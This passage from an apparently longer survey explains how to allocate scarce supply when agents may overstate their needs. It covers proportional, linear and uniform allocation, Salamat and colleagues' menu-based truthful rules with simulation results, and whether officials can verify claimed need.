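A supplier faces the same problem when retailers order more than it can produce. Lariviere and Cachon (1999), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity*, analysed three common rules. Under proportional allocation, retailers receive capacity in proportion to their orders. Under linear allocation, the supplier subtracts the same amount from every order. With either rule, there may be no Nash equilibrium, a set of orders in which no retailer would want to change its own order alone. A retailer can then justify ordering any amount above its real need.

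Uniform allocation splits the supply equally among retailers, except that those who want less than an equal share get what they want and the others split the rest equally. This rule always has exactly one equilibrium, in which all retailers order what they need. However, *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, which the same two researchers published in 1999, showed that no rule can both make retailers order honestly and maximise their total profit.

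People in laboratory experiments only partly followed the theory. ZLC, a logistics research centre in Zaragoza, found that participants ordered their true demand less than 10% of the time under the proportional and linear rules. They did so 45% of the time under the uniform rule, even though that rule gives no reason to lie. Their orders also deviated less from their true demand under the uniform rule.

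#### Which rules make honesty the best choice

Salamat and colleagues study the sequential version, in which agents arrive one at a time and only the agent itself knows its need. An agent benefits from supply up to its true need and incurs a penalty α for each unit beyond it, for example because it has to store or throw away the surplus. This α is unrelated to the power means. Demands are independent, and the planner announces the allocation rule before each agent reports.

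An agent that can report anything is in effect choosing from all the amounts that the rule might hand out. Truthful reporting is therefore optimal only if the rule already gives each agent the amount it likes best from that list. Salamat and colleagues prove that the rules with this property are exactly those that a planner can build as follows:

1. Choose a closed set of amounts, which works as a menu.
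2. If the agent's need is on the menu, hand out exactly that amount.
3. If the need is below the smallest amount or above the largest, hand out the nearest one.
4. If the need falls in a gap between two amounts v and u, hand out v if the need is below (v + αu)/(1 + α) and u if it is above.

Suppose the menu contains every amount up to 0.4, plus 0.6. With α = 1, the cutoff between 0.4 and 0.6 is 0.5, so an agent that needs 0.45 gets 0.4 and one that needs 0.55 gets 0.6. With α = 4, agents dislike a surplus more, and the cutoff rises to 0.56.

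The result does not depend on the planner's objective, and it explains why a planner cannot simply equalise fill rates when needs are private. Agents that need 1 and 2 would both take the larger of two amounts if neither amount exceeded either agent's need.

#### When a cap is enough

The simplest menu contains every amount up to a cap C, so the agent gets its full need or C, whichever is smaller. First come, first served is such a rule, with the remaining supply as the cap. A cap is always optimal for the last agent. Salamat and colleagues prove that with two agents, a cap is also optimal for the first one if its penalty for a surplus is small enough. If larger needs are at least as likely as smaller ones over the relevant range, any penalty up to 1 is small enough. The planner's objective is their version of the forward objective.

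The size of the penalty matters because agents whose needs fall in the upper 1/(1 + α) of a gap get more than they need. With a small penalty, this share is almost the whole gap, so removing the gap saves supply. With a large penalty, most agents in the gap get less than they need, which can help a planner who wants to keep some supply for later.

In their counterexample, the supply is 0.45 and the penalty is 10. Agent 1 needs either around 0.15 or around 0.5, and agent 2 usually needs more than 0.8.

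| Best rule of each kind tried | Amount if agent 1 needs 0.15 | Amount if agent 1 needs 0.5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap at 0.169 | 0.15 | 0.169 | 0.35 |
| Any amount up to 0.071, or 0.176 | 0.071 | 0.176 | 0.37 |

Under the cap, an agent with a small need gets everything it asks for, which leaves too little for agent 2. The menu with a gap gives the agent with a small need about half of what it needs, close to the fill rate that agent 2 can then expect. The penalty stops the agent from overstating its need, because it would rather receive too little than take 0.176 and be penalized for the surplus.

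When a cap is not optimal, the planner has to search over all possible menus. Salamat and colleagues restrict amounts to a grid and turn the search at each stop into finding the longest path through a graph. This works because the cutoff between two neighbouring amounts depends only on those two. The running time is of order nM⁴ for n agents and M grid steps, and the loss from using the grid shrinks with the square root of the step size.

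#### What ignoring misreporting costs

Salamat and colleagues simulated 1,440 settings with three agents. They compared the score of the best policy when agents are honest, the score of that policy when a planner announces it and the agents misreport to their own advantage, and the score of the best truthful rule.

Ignoring misreporting caused the largest losses when supply was moderately scarce. The average loss was 36.4% when supply was 40% of expected demand and 34.0% when it was 60%. Agents gain little by exaggerating when supply is very low, because the planner gives even high reports a small amount, and they get what they need without exaggerating when supply is plentiful.

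The best truthful rule recovered part of the loss. With a penalty of 0.1, it raised the score by an average of 12.0% when the coefficient of variation of each agent's demand was 0.5, and by 7.9% when it was 1.5. Raising the penalty to 5 increased the 7.9% gain only to 8.5%. These averages cover all supply levels, so they can't be compared directly with the peak losses of 36.4% and 34.0%. In the simulations, every agent misreports as profitably as possible, so the results are pessimistic for a planner whose agents are sometimes honest.

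#### Can officials check?

Manshadi and colleagues rule out overstated need, arguing that officials can verify need and that the law punishes false claims. They cite the Disaster Fraud Act and, as an example, a settlement that federal prosecutors proposed in 2019 in a fraud lawsuit against New York City.

Some kinds of need are easier to verify than others. An inspector can examine a damaged building, but a state that asks for ventilators is forecasting how many patients it will have, and a forecast that turns out too high is not evidence of fraud. Salamat and colleagues cite the US Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, which reported concerns that states may have requested more supplies than they needed during the pandemic. They also mention GetUsPPE, a nonprofit that received more than 7,000 requests for protective equipment within three weeks. It could not have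 inspected that many facilities in that time, and it allocated supplies according to what they said they needed.

A planner who cannot check reports can still reach the ex-ante limit with fixed reserves, which are caps that no report can change. An agent therefore gains nothing by exaggerating, and even one that always takes its whole reserve takes nothing from the others. With many agents, however, fixed reserves guarantee far less ex post than PPA does.
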